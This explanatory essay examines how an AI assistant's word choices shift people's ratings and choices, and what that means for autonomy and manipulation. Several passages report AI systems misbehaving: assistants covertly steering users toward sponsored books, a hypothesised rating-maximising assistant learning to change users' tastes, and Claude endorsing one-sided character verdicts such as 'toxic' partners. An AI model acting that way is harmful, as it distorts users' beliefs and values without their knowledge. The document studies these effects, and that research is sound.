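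The two designs work well together. Everyone rates the hotel twice and reads a randomly assigned text in between, with one group getting a balanced text. Any drift caused by repeated rating should then appear in all the groups.

### The formula for directional influence

Wang and colleagues define the influence of a text as the change in a person's rating, and directional influence as that change multiplied by the text's valence:

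influence = rating after − rating before

directional influence = influence × valence

The valence is 1 for a favourable text and −1 for an unfavourable one. Suppose four travellers rate the hotel from 0 to 10 before and after reading a summary:

| Summary | Before | After | Influence | Directional influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lively" | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| "Noisy" | 6 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| "Noisy" | 5 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
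| "Lively" | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Influence averages 0, which makes the summaries look harmless. Directional influence averages 0.5, because the first two travellers moved in the direction their text favoured and only the third, who may like noisy streets, moved against it.

The formula gives a neutral text a directional influence of 0, however much the text changes people's ratings, because its valence is 0. The result also depends on people's earlier ratings. In the Amazon experiment, each extra point on the earlier rating went with a further shift of about 0.18 points in people's feelings about the product. Wang and colleagues therefore included the earlier rating in their statistical model, and they report the shift for someone whose earlier rating was average.

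### Whether a rating moved, and how far

Many people don't change their rating at all. Depending on the condition, between 23% and 60% of the ratings in the Amazon experiment stayed where they were. An average shift of 0.5 points could mean that half of the readers moved by one point or that an eighth of them moved by four. These possibilities have quite different practical consequences, so it helps to split the average:

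average shift = share who moved × average shift among those who moved

Wang and colleagues used a two-part model. The first part estimates the chance that a rating changes in either direction, and the second estimates the size and direction of the change among people whose ratings changed. When the AI summary agreed with the customer reviews, it was less likely than the reviews to change a rating, but the ratings that did change moved about as far with either source. The single average had shown no significant difference between the two sources in this case. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

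The second part, the average shift among those who moved, is easy to misread because the wording affects who moves. Suppose "pleasant" moves the ratings of two of ten travellers by 2 points each, while "lively" moves the same two by 2 points and another four by 1 point. The average among those who moved is 2 points for "pleasant" and 1.33 for "lively", although "lively" had at least as much effect on every traveller. Across all ten, the averages are 0.4 and 0.8.

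Some of the zeros also occur because the scale is coarse. A traveller whose opinion improves slightly may still tick 4 out of 5, so a finer scale would probably record fewer unchanged ratings.

### Choices with something at stake

Choices with real consequences are better evidence that an opinion has changed than ratings are, but researchers need to set the stakes carefully. In the sponsored-book experiments, Salvi and colleagues let people keep their chosen book or take money. In a pilot, almost everybody took the money when it was $2, which would have hidden any difference between the conditions. At $1, about 35% kept the book, so the share could rise or fall between conditions.

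Choice rates can also hit a ceiling. GPT-4o chose both the product with the serial-number sentence and the best-seller in nearly every trial at equal prices, so on that measure the two sentences look equally strong. Raising the price separated them, since the first was worth 2% and the second 12.9%. Price can even reverse a ranking:

| Extra sentence | Chosen at equal price | Extra price it offset |
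|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock" (against no sentence) | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 72% | 22.3% |

The second row shows an equivalence frame that had a large effect. Two other frames, "25% of shoppers" against "1 in 4 shoppers" and "4.8 out of 5" against "9.6 out of 10", had practically no effect on GPT-4o. Unlike the frame in the second row, these change the numbers but not the valence.

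Researchers could use the same method with travellers, by raising the price of the "lively" hotel until half of them book the other one. But the answer depends on how much people care about money as well as on the word:

price equivalent = pull of the wording / sensitivity to price

When a product carried certain extra sentences, Amazon's Nova Micro model kept choosing it at more than double the price. But price barely affected this model. With no extra sentence on either of two identical items, it picked the more expensive one 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%. Its willingness to accept the doubled price therefore didn't show that the sentences were extraordinarily persuasive.

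Researchers can also explain the experiment afterwards and let people choose again. If a traveller cancels the hotel once she learns that the assistant was promoting it, the wording probably got her to do something she doesn't endorse. However, she might cancel because she is annoyed at the deception, or stay because she doesn't want to look fickle. Salvi and colleagues also offered a second choice to people who had used the ordinary search page, which gives some idea of how many change their minds anyway. But the second choice was still between the book and a dollar. Letting people pick a book again from even-handed descriptions would show more directly what they would have chosen without the persuasion.

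### Sensitivity and criterion

When an assistant advises a traveller on a factual matter, such as whether a street is quiet enough for a light sleeper, measuring only the accuracy of her judgments can hide an effect of wording. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes between her *sensitivity*, which is her ability to tell quiet streets from loud ones, and her *criterion*, which is the amount of evidence she needs before she says "quiet enough".

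The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate H is how often she accepts streets that really are quiet, and the false-alarm rate F is how often she accepts streets that are loud. The function Z converts each rate into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

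A negative criterion means that she accepts streets on little evidence, and a positive one that she demands a lot. These invented figures show what kinder descriptions might do:

| | Even-handed descriptions | Kind descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets accepted (H) | 69% | 84% |
| Loud streets accepted (F) | 31% | 50% |
| Correct, if half the streets are quiet | 69% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
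| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.5 |

Her accuracy hardly changes, and she can still tell the streets apart just as well. But she now accepts half of the loud streets instead of fewer than a third.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a pattern of this kind when they compared designs for AI advice. They gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a recommendation from a system that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

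Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The criterion did:

| Design | Difference in criterion from no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration only | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three groups that received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but they did not differ in how much evidence they needed to say so. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, although no participant was a professional in anything the experiment tested.

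Calling the shift a "hidden bias" is debatable. The baseline criterion was 1.16, meaning people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The recommendations moved them closer to 0, where they would lean neither way. Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. For a traveller who needs her sleep, accepting a loud street is worse than rejecting a quiet one. The difference between the plain recommendation and exploration alone is also small (0.10) compared with the uncertainty in each estimate (a standard error of 0.06).

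The experiment varied the type of help, not the descriptors, so it shows how the method works but doesn't show an effect of wording. The method also needs questions with right answers. Whether a street is "quiet enough to sleep" can be checked against its noise level. Calling a hotel charming can't be counted as a false alarm, because there is no right answer to compare it with.

### Measuring the system's text

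Researchers can also look for slant in the text itself, which is much cheaper than recruiting readers. Alessa and colleagues measured the share of summaries whose framing differs from the source's.

If an AI system summarizes 20 reviews of the hotel, and three summaries are kinder than their source and one is harsher, the share that differ in tone is 4 / 20, or 20%. Subtracting the harsher share from the kinder share gives the slant, which is 10 percentage points here.

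These figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. Alessa and colleagues checked their judge against the star ratings of reviews, but summaries and broadcast interviews don't have star ratings, so this check doesn't establish how accurately the judge labels summaries or interviews.

When an assistant describes several options, the natural measure is how much the frequency of praise or caveats differs between them. Suppose a travel assistant is asked for the same comparison 100 times and warns about the busy hotel in 20 answers and the quieter one in 70. The difference is 50 percentage points, but the quieter hotel may have more drawbacks. Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the sponsored books at random. An outside auditor who can't do that could give the assistant two hotels with the same facts, swap their names, and check whether the same name still gets more warnings.

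Word-category counts are simpler still. A program counts how many words in a description appear on a list, such as a list of favourable adjectives, and divides by the description's length. Anyone can check the result, and repeated runs give the same one. But a simple count finds two unfavourable words in "not noisy, and never a nuisance", and it scores "quiet" the same for a bedroom, where it is praise, and a nightclub, where it is a warning. Counts are most useful for comparing thousands of similar texts, where such errors may affect the groups being compared about equally.

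A language model acting as judge can take context into account. It reads each text and scores it against a *rubric*, a written list of qualities with instructions for scoring them. The scores depend on whether the rubric's writer included the right qualities.

### A sentence about packaging

In the experiment on AI shoppers, Buecheler and colleagues needed product descriptions without persuasive content, so that only the added sentences could persuade. They kept the two descriptions in each pair within 15% of each other in length. For the headphones, they had Claude Opus score every description from 1 to 5 on nine kinds of persuasion, including scarcity, emotional language and storytelling. They told it to give any hint of persuasion at least a 3. Every description scored 1 on all nine. One of the researchers also read all the pairs, including those for coffee machines, and found nothing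 wrong with them.

Yet the judge had also passed the sentence "Ships in recyclable packaging", which raised the price at which a model would still recommend the product. The sentence is factual but also appeals to a value, and none of the nine categories covered environmental or moral appeals. The researchers later added a tenth category but did not rescore the descriptions with it.

They found the sentence because they had measured its effect on choices. A rubric for hotel descriptions could similarly miss "family-run" or "locally owned", which sound like plain facts but may well sway a traveller. Testing a sample of supposedly neutral sentences on readers is a sensible check on any judge, human or AI.

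### OpenAI's test of political wording

Developers use similar methods to measure slanted wording about politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an automated test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the topics came from American party platforms and cultural debates, and 52.5% of the prompts were about policy, 26.7% were about culture, and 20.8% asked for opinions. The prompts ranged from liberal to conservative, and some used deliberately emotional language.

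The test looks for five kinds of bias in the answers:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- mirroring or amplifying the user's stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- giving one viewpoint and leaving out others
- declining to engage without a valid reason

Much of this concerns wording and emphasis, which a multiple-choice test can't detect. MediaPost quotes OpenAI's criticism that existing tests, such as the Political Compass, often use that format. According to MediaPost, the new test is based on the principle that a model can adapt its tone to the user, but the slant of a prompt shouldn't affect the facts, arguments or viewpoints in the answer. Under this principle, the travel assistant would give the same facts about the street to a user who calls it lively and to one who calls it noisy.

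OpenAI found that its models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had 30% less bias than earlier models. According to The Decoder, strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, but the gap seemed smaller in GPT-5 than in its predecessors.

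The comparison between prompts is the most useful part because it shows when slant appears. The 30% figure is harder to interpret because it is a relative reduction on the company's own scale and doesn't show how often users get slanted answers. The test also doesn't measure how answers affect readers, and an answer with a low bias score could still change somebody's mind.

### The baseline problem

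An experiment that compares "lively" with "noisy" can measure the difference between them, but not how much each word contributes. If the ratings are 6.6 and 5.8, the explanation depends on what travellers would have said after a neutral description:

| Rating after a neutral description | Effect of "lively" | Effect of "noisy" |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 6.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 6.6 | 0 | −0.8 |

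The same gap of 0.8 points can arise in different ways. In the first row, an assistant inflates the hotel's rating by writing "lively". In the last row, "lively" does not inflate the rating, but "noisy" unfairly lowers it.

In the price experiment with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", GPT-4o responded differently to the two frames, but the result doesn't show whether "keep" raised its evaluation or "returns" lowered it. The Amazon experiment used the rating given just before the summary as its baseline. For people who saw the summary before the reviews, that rating reflected only the seller's own description, which is hardly neutral. The others had also read a set of favourable or unfavourable customer reviews by then.

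Adding a neutral description is the obvious solution, but one is hard to write. "Sound on the street reaches 65 decibels at night" contains no evaluative adjective, yet the exact figure may alarm people who would not otherwise have thought about noise. Travellers who are told nothing about sound will assume whatever is normal for a city hotel, and they also have less information than the other groups.

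A text that is neutral for one audience may not be neutral for another. Buecheler and colleagues used a dull sentence about a printed identification code as a control, and it worked reasonably well with GPT-4o. But Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose headphones with that sentence over headphones with a different dull sentence only 32% of the time. As a result, the best-seller sentence appeared to be worth 16.6% when the rival headphones carried the identification code sentence but 2.0% when they had no extra sentence, so most of the larger effect came from the control.

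Buecheler and colleagues therefore treat the comparison text as part of the quantity they measure. For the hotel, a study would separately report the effect of "lively" against "noisy", against a decibel figure, and against no mention of sound. If "lively" raises ratings in all three comparisons, it matters less which alternative is neutral.

Audits of text need a baseline too. A summary can be favorable compared with its source reviews, with summaries of similar hotels, or with what a careful human would write from the same reviews. These comparisons can give different results. If guests exaggerate their complaints, for instance, a summary that is more favorable than the reviews could still describe the hotel fairly.

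### Feeling free and being uninfluenced

None of these measures shows whether people feel that they made their own decision. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, argues that recommender systems need a measure of autonomy, much as they already have measures of fairness, and that psychology can supply one. He proposes the *Index of Autonomous Functioning*, a questionnaire with three subscales:

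- self-congruence, or how far people's actions fit their own values
- interest-taking, or how curious they are about their own feelings and reactions
- low susceptibility to control, or how well they resist pressure

The index measures a lasting trait of a person. Varshney suggests averaging it over a system's users to assess the system, and cites research that used it this way to study new technologies for older adults. It could in principle detect a change after months of using an assistant, if people were randomly assigned to assistants. A single adjective in a hotel description is unlikely to affect it. A study of a single choice would need questions about that choice, such as whether the traveller felt pressured or thought the decision was her own.

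Feeling free to choose is weak evidence of not being influenced. Questionnaires record only the influence people notice, and a description that makes a hotel sound appealing doesn't feel like pressure. In the sponsored-book experiments, most people the assistant was steering reported no bias. Participants in the Amazon experiment were somewhat better at identifying what influenced them. About two thirds of the time, the source they ranked as more helpful was also the one that moved their rating more. But the correlation between a source's rank and its measured influence was only about 0.2, and most mistakes understated the AI summary's influence.

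A randomised experiment can measure both influence and perceived autonomy. If travellers who read "lively" or "noisy" all rate their freedom of choice at 6 out of 7, but the two groups' ratings of the hotel differ by 0.8 points, the autonomy scale has failed to detect the influence. A low autonomy score is also ambiguous, because a prominent warning about AI could make travellers feel manipulated by an assistant that describes every hotel fairly.

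## What wording effects mean for decision autonomy

A changed rating doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Friends, guidebooks and the weather also affect how a traveller feels about a hotel, and few people would say that good weather undermines her autonomy. Whether an assistant's wording can undermine it depends on what makes a decision a person's own, and philosophers disagree about that.

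Suppose a traveller tells an AI assistant that she wants a fun weekend, having said in an earlier chat that she sleeps badly. The assistant recommends a hotel, accurately describing it as on "a lively street near the square, with bars open until 2 a.m.", and she books it.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish she didn't want it. In Frankfurt's view, people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. An unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing she could resist the craving, doesn't act freely in this sense, but a willing addict does. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but other philosophers adopted his idea as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political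 Philosophy*.

The traveller passes Frankfurt's test if, on reflection, she is glad to want a weekend among the bars. How she came to want it doesn't matter. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, see this as a well-known weakness of such views, which usually imply that a thoroughly manipulated person can be autonomous.

Gerald Dworkin at first also required people to identify with their motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later required only that they be able to change their preferences in light of unforced reflection. The traveller probably meets this condition too, since she can reread the sentence, notice the closing time and remember how badly she sleeps. A single adjective rarely removes that ability, though it may make her less likely to use it.

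Endorsement also faces a regress problem unrelated to AI. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman who was raised to believe that women should be subordinate to men, and who sincerely approves of her life on that basis. If her approval counts only when she has examined the values behind it, she must use other values to examine them, and those need examining too. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes two kinds of reply. Frankfurt focuses on the structure of a person's present desires, while Dworkin and John Christman focus on the process that produced them.

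### A history one would not reject

Christman holds that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted how it developed, had she paid attention to that process, and if her capacity to reflect is working properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that endorsement doesn't count on such accounts if conditions effectively prevent people from reflecting at all.

Whether the traveller's choice was autonomous in Christman's sense depends on why the assistant used the word "lively". She would probably not object if it chose the word because most guests enjoyed the street, but she probably would if it did so because the hotel pays a commission. The description and the booking are the same in both cases, so a researcher who recorded only her choice could not tell whether it was autonomous.

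The test is hard to apply because it is open to the same influence of wording that it is meant to detect. Someone has to describe the process to her, and she might reject "the company takes a cut for sending you there" but accept "partner hotels help keep the assistant free," though both could describe the same arrangement.

### Competence and authenticity

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes autonomy as requiring both competence, the ability to make informed judgments, and authenticity, which means that the values behind those judgments are really the person's own. Both can vary between areas of life, so an assistant could weaken someone's autonomy in choosing hotels without affecting it in other areas.

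One worry about competence is that AI systems seldom show when they are failing. Radiologists can see when a patient has breathed during a scan and know that the image will be poor. But when an AI assistant describes a place as "lively", the word looks the same whether it summarises 400 reviews or echoes the traveller's request for fun. The traveller therefore can't tell when to rely on the assistant and when to check it, even if her values are entirely her own.

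Buijsman and colleagues propose that authenticity requires, at a minimum, that people be able to become aware of changes in their values. Otherwise they can't judge whether a change fits the kind of person they are. One adjective is unlikely to violate this condition, but a year of trips planned with the same assistant might, if a traveller came to care less about sleep and more about nightlife without noticing.

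Buijsman and colleagues give suggestive but indirect evidence that AI can shift people's core values unnoticed. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment on biased writing assistants, only about 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people who classified medical images with biased AI advice kept making the same kind of error after the advice stopped. These experiments concerned opinions about social media and mistakes about images, and Buijsman and colleagues present the extension to core values as a hypothesis.

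They also accept that some losses of autonomy are harmless. A programmer who relies on an AI system may write worse code without it but better code overall. Similarly, a traveller who forgets how to compare hotels but has better holidays may not have lost anything she cares about. Losing track of what makes a holiday good is more serious.

These accounts concern what happens to the traveller, not how a company treats her. To separate the two, Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish *descriptive autonomy*, which is actually governing oneself, from *normative autonomy*, which is the right to be treated as someone who can. If the company tries to steer her to the busy hotel and she books the quieter one anyway, her descriptive autonomy is intact, but the company has still treated her as a customer to exploit rather than as someone who can govern herself.

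### Three accounts of manipulation

Such treatment is usually called manipulation, which philosophers define in different ways. For Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence that steers someone's decision by exploiting her weak points, without her understanding what is moving her. Cass Sunstein doesn't require secrecy. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Michael Klenk thinks the fault is carelessness, because a manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the means of achieving it also shows the other person good reasons.

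Suppose the hotel on the busy street does pay a commission, and the company has told the assistant to favour it. On the hidden-influence account, calling the hotel "lively" is then manipulation. The traveller can see the word but not its purpose, and it appeals to her wish for fun when she ought to be thinking about her sleep.

Sunstein's account gives a less definite answer. The description includes the closing time, so she has what she needs to reflect, but whether it engages her reflection "sufficiently" is a matter of degree. The account also has trouble with information leakage, because the assistant can mislead her reasoning without bypassing it. If she reasons that people call a street lively when they like it, she is reflecting sensibly, but the commission has made that clue worthless.

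On Klenk's account, the description is clearly objectionable, because the company wanted a booking and would have wanted the same word for a traveller who slept soundly.

The accounts come apart further when the details change:

| Why the assistant wrote "lively" | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commission that nobody mentions | Yes | To some degree | Yes |
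| A commission, with a "Sponsored" label | Probably not | To some degree | Yes |
| A habit of cheerful wording that nobody intended | Unclear | To some degree | Only if someone should have checked |
| Most guests enjoyed the street | No | Slightly, if at all | No |

The sponsored-book experiments are awkward for the hidden-influence account, which holds that secrecy makes influence manipulative. Labels and warnings made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. On this account, then, labelling the commission can turn manipulation into honest persuasion while leaving it almost as effective. Defenders can reply that the label revealed the sponsorship but not how the assistant was arguing, so part of the influence stayed hidden. That seems right, but it means that very few labels would reveal enough to stop the influence from being manipulative.

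Carelessness, in Klenk's sense, fits assistants best because it covers both the labelled commission and some unintended slant. Its drawback is that it also covers much ordinary advertising, and people who think most advertisements are merely annoying will find "manipulation" too strong a word.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Manipulation is usually deliberate, and a language model may not have intentions. But its wording can still be manipulative when a company wrote the instruction behind it, because the company has the intention and uses the model as it would use a brochure.

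An assistant trained to maximise ratings over many trips might learn to change travellers' tastes, as in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

One response is to define intention by behaviour alone. Under this definition, a system aims at a result if it changes its words in whatever way keeps producing that result. The book-selling assistants meet this standard, because the software picked the sponsored books at random and the assistants' praise shifted to whichever books it picked. TripAdvisor's summaries described hotels of all kinds more warmly than guests did, which looks more like a general tendency than an aim.

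Another response is to look for carelessness in the people responsible for the model instead of intention in the model itself. Buijsman and colleagues point out that some accounts of manipulation emphasise intentions, while Klenk's emphasises carelessness. A company that rewards its assistant for bookings and never examines how the assistant gets them has been careless about its customers' reasons, even if the model has no intentions.

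Whether to call this manipulation matters for blame, and perhaps for law. It matters less to the traveller, because an unintended slant can change her judgment as much as an intended one and would be just as hard to notice. Buijsman and colleagues add that influence on a single action is easier to correct than a change in values, because people whose values have changed no longer have a clear standard for seeing that anything is wrong.

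### No wording is free of influence

The most serious objection to this argument is that the assistant has to describe the hotel somehow. Calling it "noisy" would also influence the traveller, as would giving a decibel figure or not mentioning the street. If every description influences the traveller, influence can't be what is wrong with calling the hotel "lively".

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave this argument its best-known form in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and that dish will sell better, so the person who arranges the food can't avoid influencing what people eat. She may as well put the healthy dishes first. Thaler and Sunstein call such influences *nudges* when they change behaviour without removing any options. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Sunstein wrote that choice architecture and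 nudges are inevitable and that "it is therefore pointless to wish them away".

Some influence is unavoidable in any description, but that doesn't make every influence equally acceptable, just as the fact that every judge has a background doesn't make bribery acceptable. Sunstein himself rules out nudges with illicit ends and says that officials owe citizens transparency.

Equally strong influences can have different purposes. An assistant that calls the street "lively" to report guests' opinions accurately would switch to "noisy" if the guests complained, while one that uses the word to earn a commission would not.

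Descriptions also differ in how clearly they show that a word is someone's judgment. "Lively" on its own reads like a fact about the street, but "lively, according to most guests, though several couldn't sleep" shows the traveller where the word came from and that some guests would have chosen a different one.

Some influences are easier to correct than others. If the word "lively" misleads a traveler about how noisy a hotel is, she will find out when she spends an evening there, or by calling the hotel while she can still cancel. But if the assistant has persuaded her over several months that location matters more than sleep, facts about the street won't correct that.

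It also matters how many people read descriptions from the same source. Suppose each guest's choice of words pushes a reader's rating up or down, typically by about a point, and the guests don't influence each other. The average push from 25 guests will then typically be about 0.2 points (1/√25), because most of their slants cancel. Averaging 25 descriptions from one assistant doesn't reduce the push if they all have the same slant. Millions of other travellers read that assistant's descriptions too, so their opinions are no longer an independent check on the reader's own.

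### Koralus on planned and unplanned frames

Koralus rejects the claim that nudges are inevitable. He gives several reasons, and they are not equally convincing.

Framing effects are less common than popular books suggest. Many ways of wording a choice produce much the same results, experience weakens some effects, and one meta-analysis found no evidence that nudges work once it corrected for publication bias. These findings are a reason for caution about nudges in general, but they offer little reassurance about descriptor choice. "Lively" and "noisy" are not equivalent, and large field trials of dining-hall labels have found that descriptive words change what food people take.

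Koralus's distinction between planned and unplanned frames is more persuasive. Cities need some layout, but many old towns grew without a planner, and calling the result "urban planning" would hide the difference. Sunstein stretches "architecture" in this way when he applies it to a gust of wind or a romantic moon. Koralus thinks the difference matters because unplanned orders such as markets and science can correct themselves as many people try things, see what happens and adjust, whereas a planner's frame is limited by the accuracy of the planner's model of the world.

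An AI assistant is partly an unplanned order and partly a planned one. Its vocabulary grew out of the writing of millions of people, but a company then adjusted it, and the assistant uses it for every description. Koralus values unplanned orders because different speakers can notice each other's mistakes. An assistant can lack this check even if nobody has told it to steer users.

He also objects to personalised nudges. People can argue in public about a warning label because everybody sees the same one. If an assistant words each hotel's description differently for each user, users have no shared text to argue about, and they would learn almost nothing from a notice that the system "may contain nudges".

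This worry and the one about a single voice for millions can apply to the same assistant, although they seem to conflict. Uniform wording gives everybody the same slant, whereas personalised wording could vary the slant but would be harder for outsiders to inspect. An assistant has both faults if it pursues one aim for all its users but chooses different words for each. If it earns a commission on the busy hotel, for example, it might describe the hotel as "lively" to one traveller, "historic" to another and "convenient for the early train" to a third.

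Koralus also asks whom the assistant acts for. He doubts that people would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome health warnings they disliked, so such personalised nudges make sense mainly if somebody else controls the system. The same question applies to hotels. Hardly anyone would hire a travel agent to make noisy streets sound better, although plenty of people might hire one to talk them out of spending another weekend at home.

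### Descriptions that help people see what they care about

People would not necessarily be freer if they were given only bare facts. Koralus describes a dilemma in which refusing help from AI leaves people overwhelmed by complicated choices, while accepting it may let somebody else set their priorities. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that recommendations can help people with limited time and attention choose in line with their own goals. They call it naive to imagine a self free of outside influence.

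Descriptive wording can add to a person's competence to decide. Many travellers can't tell from "65 decibels at midnight" whether they would sleep, even though the figure is precise. "You would hear music and conversation from the front rooms until about two" tells them much more. If a traveller then remembers lying awake above a café last summer and rather enjoying it, the description has helped her learn something about her own preferences.

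People often discover what they value while making a decision, a point Koralus takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. He warns that an assistant involved in very many decisions could therefore end up shaping the criteria people use to evaluate their choices. But good descriptions are useful for the same reason. A traveller with no settled view of lively streets needs some way to form one, and a well-chosen word can prompt her to think about whether she likes them, although it can also stop her from thinking about it.

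A reasonable way to separate the two is to ask whether the description helps her predict her own reaction. "Lively" passes this test if travellers who read it are about as happy at midnight as they expected to be, but fails if light sleepers who read it are regularly miserable, even if they liked the word. The test works for hotels because people soon find out what the night is like. It works much less well for choosing a career, because the experience may change the person who judges it.

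### What endorsement after disclosure can show

Christman's account suggests testing whether people still stand by their choice after they learn how the assistant steered them. In the sponsored-book experiments, most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning which books were sponsored.

Such a result is evidence that most of them didn't feel tricked into something they didn't want, though indifference or inertia could also explain it.

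Someone can keep the book and still object to how the assistant persuaded her, just as she can love her car and resent the salesman who lied to sell it. Christman's condition concerns the process, so a researcher should ask people whether they mind how the assistant persuaded them, as well as whether they still want what they chose. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) follows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit in distinguishing opting, in which people face a major choice as their own, from drifting into a future through inertia. People may be happy with a life they drifted into, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they chose it.

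People judge their choice by the standards they have after an assistant has steered them. In the weighted-sum model, for example, the traveller rated the busy hotel 5.8 and the quieter one 6.2 before the assistant intervened.

Suppose "lively" made her imagine the street as more pleasant than it is, which raised her rating of the busy hotel from 5.8 to 6.6. Disclosure works in this case because, once she learns that a commission was the reason for the word, she can set it aside and return to 5.8. She then prefers the quieter hotel and switches.

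Suppose instead that the assistant kept stressing the location until she gave it more weight and quiet less. The busy hotel again scores 6.6, but the quieter one has fallen to 5.6. She learns about the commission, thinks carefully, and still prefers the busy hotel by one point, because she is judging with her new weights. Her endorsement is sincere and would satisfy Frankfurt, but it can't show whether the assistant replaced her priorities or helped her discover them.

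We could learn somewhat more from an experiment that steers people in opposite directions. Travellers would be randomly assigned to an assistant that promotes the busy hotel or one that promotes the quieter hotel. Everyone would then get a full explanation of the steering and choose again from even-handed descriptions. If the same share of each group chose the busy hotel, the explanation would have undone the steering. If most people in each group stood by the hotel their assistant had promoted, their endorsement would mainly reflect which assistant they got. People who were indifferent might also stay with their first choice, so the hotels would have to differ in ways that people care about.

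### Disempowerment in real conversations

The experiments on wording all took place in situations that researchers had designed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead, analysing about 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

Under one definition, people are *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. This definition concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, not whether she keeps the capacity to decide. It also allows for harmless deference, since following a doctor's advice can serve a patient's own values.

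In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone thinking of leaving a job. Her value judgment becomes distorted if talking to Claude leads her to put titles or pay ahead of the creative work she really cares about. In the weighted-sum model, this is a change in the weights she gives to these factors.

A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. For value judgments, the sign is that users hand their moral judgments over to the AI. This is rated mild if they occasionally ask for its opinion, moderate if they regularly treat it as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if they systematically outsource moral judgment to it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest.

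| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but assistants have many users. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, 1 in 2,100 is about 48,000 a day. The risk is also concentrated in some topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

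The conversations about values often depended on evaluative descriptors. Most commonly, Claude judged somebody's character, calling partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "manipulative" based on one person's account. If the traveller complains that her boyfriend booked the noisy hotel without asking her, "thoughtless" and "controlling" could both describe what he did, but she might end the relationship if Claude calls him "controlling".

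Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgment and that Claude went along with it. This differs from the hidden influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe. Still, someone who asks for a verdict hasn't agreed to a careless one.

The study provides much less evidence about how often distortion occurs. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had occurred, such as expressions of regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. They note that finding no cases is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method depends on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. People whose values have shifted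 without their noticing are the least likely to do that.

The ratings could be off in either direction. Claude's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe would account for over 40% of the severe value-judgment cases. But the filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs.

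The study also provides little evidence about hotel adjectives. It did not vary the wording of any answer, and the researchers define "values" as guiding principles that hold across situations, so their method would hardly detect a new liking for busy streets. It would also hardly detect a traveller who read "lively" and booked the room without asking for moral guidance. The method picks up people who openly hand over their judgment, so it can miss those who are influenced by a descriptor while believing they are judging for themselves.

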